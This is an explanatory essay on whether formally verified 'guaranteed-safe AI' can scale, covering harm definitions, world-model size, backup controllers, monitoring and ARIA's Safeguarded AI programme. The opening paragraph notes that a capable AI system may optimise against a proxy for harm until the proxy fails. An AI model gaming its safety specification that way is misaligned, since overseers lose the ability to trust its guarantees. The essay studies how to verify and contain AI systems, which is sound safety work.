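Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI system optimises against it. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate, which is a reason to expect definitions of harm to grow. This makes the surveys of requirements less reassuring, because Dwyer and colleagues recorded temporal patterns but not the size of the definitions inside them.

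Some definitions of harm depend on more than one run. Under one that Dalrymple and colleagues consider a good starting point, an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. To check this for every run, a tool has to follow two copies of the world, one with the actual event and one with the alternative, keeping everything outside the AI system's control the same in both. Two copies of a 300-variable model have 600 variables, which squares the number of combinations to about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using the definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

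Ammann suggests a less demanding comparison that limits how probable a harmful outcome can be relative to doing nothing. The tool can compute the two probabilities separately, without following two worlds side by side. But overall probabilities can hide harm to individuals. An AI system that injures one person and saves another from the same injury may leave the overall probability unchanged.

### The dispute over world models

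Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone could build the models. One example is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effect is to simulate it in a complete human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if these were no more complex than the simulated one, simulating a body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation.

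That figure is for one run, but a verifier has to cover every run the model allows. If the world model had to be a precise simulation, the proposal would therefore fail however short the specification was.

Ammann replies that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For the virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check would model each pair of a viral protein and a cell-surface protein in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, this would replace one simulation of a body with 150,000 separate small problems. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

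This is the same approach as checking the factory one cell at a time, and it would remove most of the state explosion if the small problems were solvable. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that biology is far from ready for such proposals, which would need quantum chemistry, and that biologists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

A sound model can also be too coarse to prove anything, like the abstraction of the two-process lock that did not record which process held it. If an engineer removes the door locks from the factory model to save 100 variables, the smaller model has to include behaviors in which people enter while the arm is moving, and the proof fails. A commenter on Ammann's reply, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible" and the whole approach "vaporware". The commenter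 would like to see a demonstration project and perhaps be proved wrong.

Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, answers the DNA objection differently in a comment on Ammann's reply. A safety board would write a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. Verification is then much easier, because the world model needs no biology. But the proof then shows only that the machine keeps to the list, not that the sequences on it are harmless. The 2024 proposal had described a more ambitious AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

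### Short horizons and probabilities

Dickson expects guarantees about approximate models "over short periods of time" at best. Ammann replies that short periods may be enough if a simple backup controller is available. The advanced AI stays in charge only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, so each check has to look only about two steps ahead. If every step has ten possible outcomes, there are 100 possible sequences over two steps and 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 steps.

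This leaves one proof without a time limit, that the backup controller keeps the system safe starting from any state that counts as recoverable. Engineers can make that proof easier by choosing a simple backup, and they have to do the proof only once.

Errors in the model still add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.001, that bound is about 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000. Checking again every ten steps reduces the computation needed for each check, but not the number of steps at which the model can be wrong. The proposal therefore includes monitoring, so that the backup can take over when observations no longer fit the model.

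Dickson also says that advocates mostly want to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé objects that this misreads the proposal, which allows a specification to state an acceptable probability of harm. Allowing some probability of harm makes the proposal more believable, but it also makes the calculation harder, because a bound on that probability depends on how likely each step is. A supermartingale certificate can still avoid a search of every state, if someone can find one.

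Defenders and critics of guaranteed-safe AI agree on some of its limits. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. A compact world model is also most plausible for such systems. Defenders and critics disagree about how many valuable or dangerous uses of AI involve systems of this kind.

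### ARIA's programme in late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this work with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann took over in 2026. At first the programme aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on the programme's applications strand.

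ARIA has since cancelled a strand of the plan that would have developed specialised AI systems for the verification work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the strand's £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

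ARIA then made cybersecurity the main application and dropped a planned funding call for software-controlled physical systems. ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Earlier projects on physical systems continue to their planned end.

The change moves the programme toward systems already described by code or circuit designs, so the proofs depend less on approximate models of the physical world. It also postpones the hardest test of the original proposal. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better security, so the decision is not evidence that models of the physical world turned out to be too large.

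Some of the theoretical work still deals directly with learned systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists one project led by Mirco Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic and another led by Alessandro Abate on the formal certification of AI agents.

### What teams have verified so far

The original proposal needs evidence in the form of a completed proof that connects a learned controller or an AI agent to an explicit model of its surroundings. The learned certificates of Giacobbe and colleagues and the invariants that AFRA found do not provide such a proof, because both concern ordinary hardware designs.

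TraceFix comes closer, since its protocols govern AI agents. But its proofs cover only the rules for locks and messages, not the content or quality of the agents' work. Its models also have at most 7.7 million states, so checking them is little evidence that a model with 300 variables could be checked.

Most of the published evidence from ARIA's programme concerns earlier stages. ARIA reports that a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. Ammann's thesis gives no state counts or dimensions for learned controllers that the programme's teams have verified.

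Ammann's reply to critics mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained entirely in simulation. Its makers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. This supports the idea that a small model can capture what matters about a complicated object. But the approximation had no certified error bound, so the robot's success does not show that a small model can also be sound.

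### Demonstrations that would change minds

A convincing test for sceptics would run a learned controller on a working physical system, such as the pumps of a water network. Engineers who did not build the controller would write the world model and the definition of harm. The team would publish the number of state variables, the size of that definition, and the times taken to find the proof and to check it. It would also report how many acceptable actions the gatekeeper blocked, since one that blocks nearly everything is easy to prove safe.

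The test should cover networks of several sizes, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 pumps. If checking time roughly doubles whenever the number of pumps doubles, the exponential number of states does not matter for this kind of system. If it doubles with every additional pump, the pessimistic reading is right, and a successful check of 10 pumps is little evidence that 80 can be checked. The pumps should share pipes and pressure, because 80 independent pumps would be as easy to check as the factory's cells.

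A separate test would keep the network and the formula G¬harm fixed and change only the definition of harm. The definition could start as a single pressure limit, then become a circuit that combines many readings, and then a series of larger and larger classifiers. If the checks slowed sharply, supporters could no longer treat a short formula as evidence that a specification takes little computation to check.

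Supporters should also lower their expectations if proofs succeed only after engineers remove from the world model the interactions that make a real network dangerous. The team could check for this by replaying records of past failures and counting how many the model allows, since a model that rules out a failure that has already happened is not sound.
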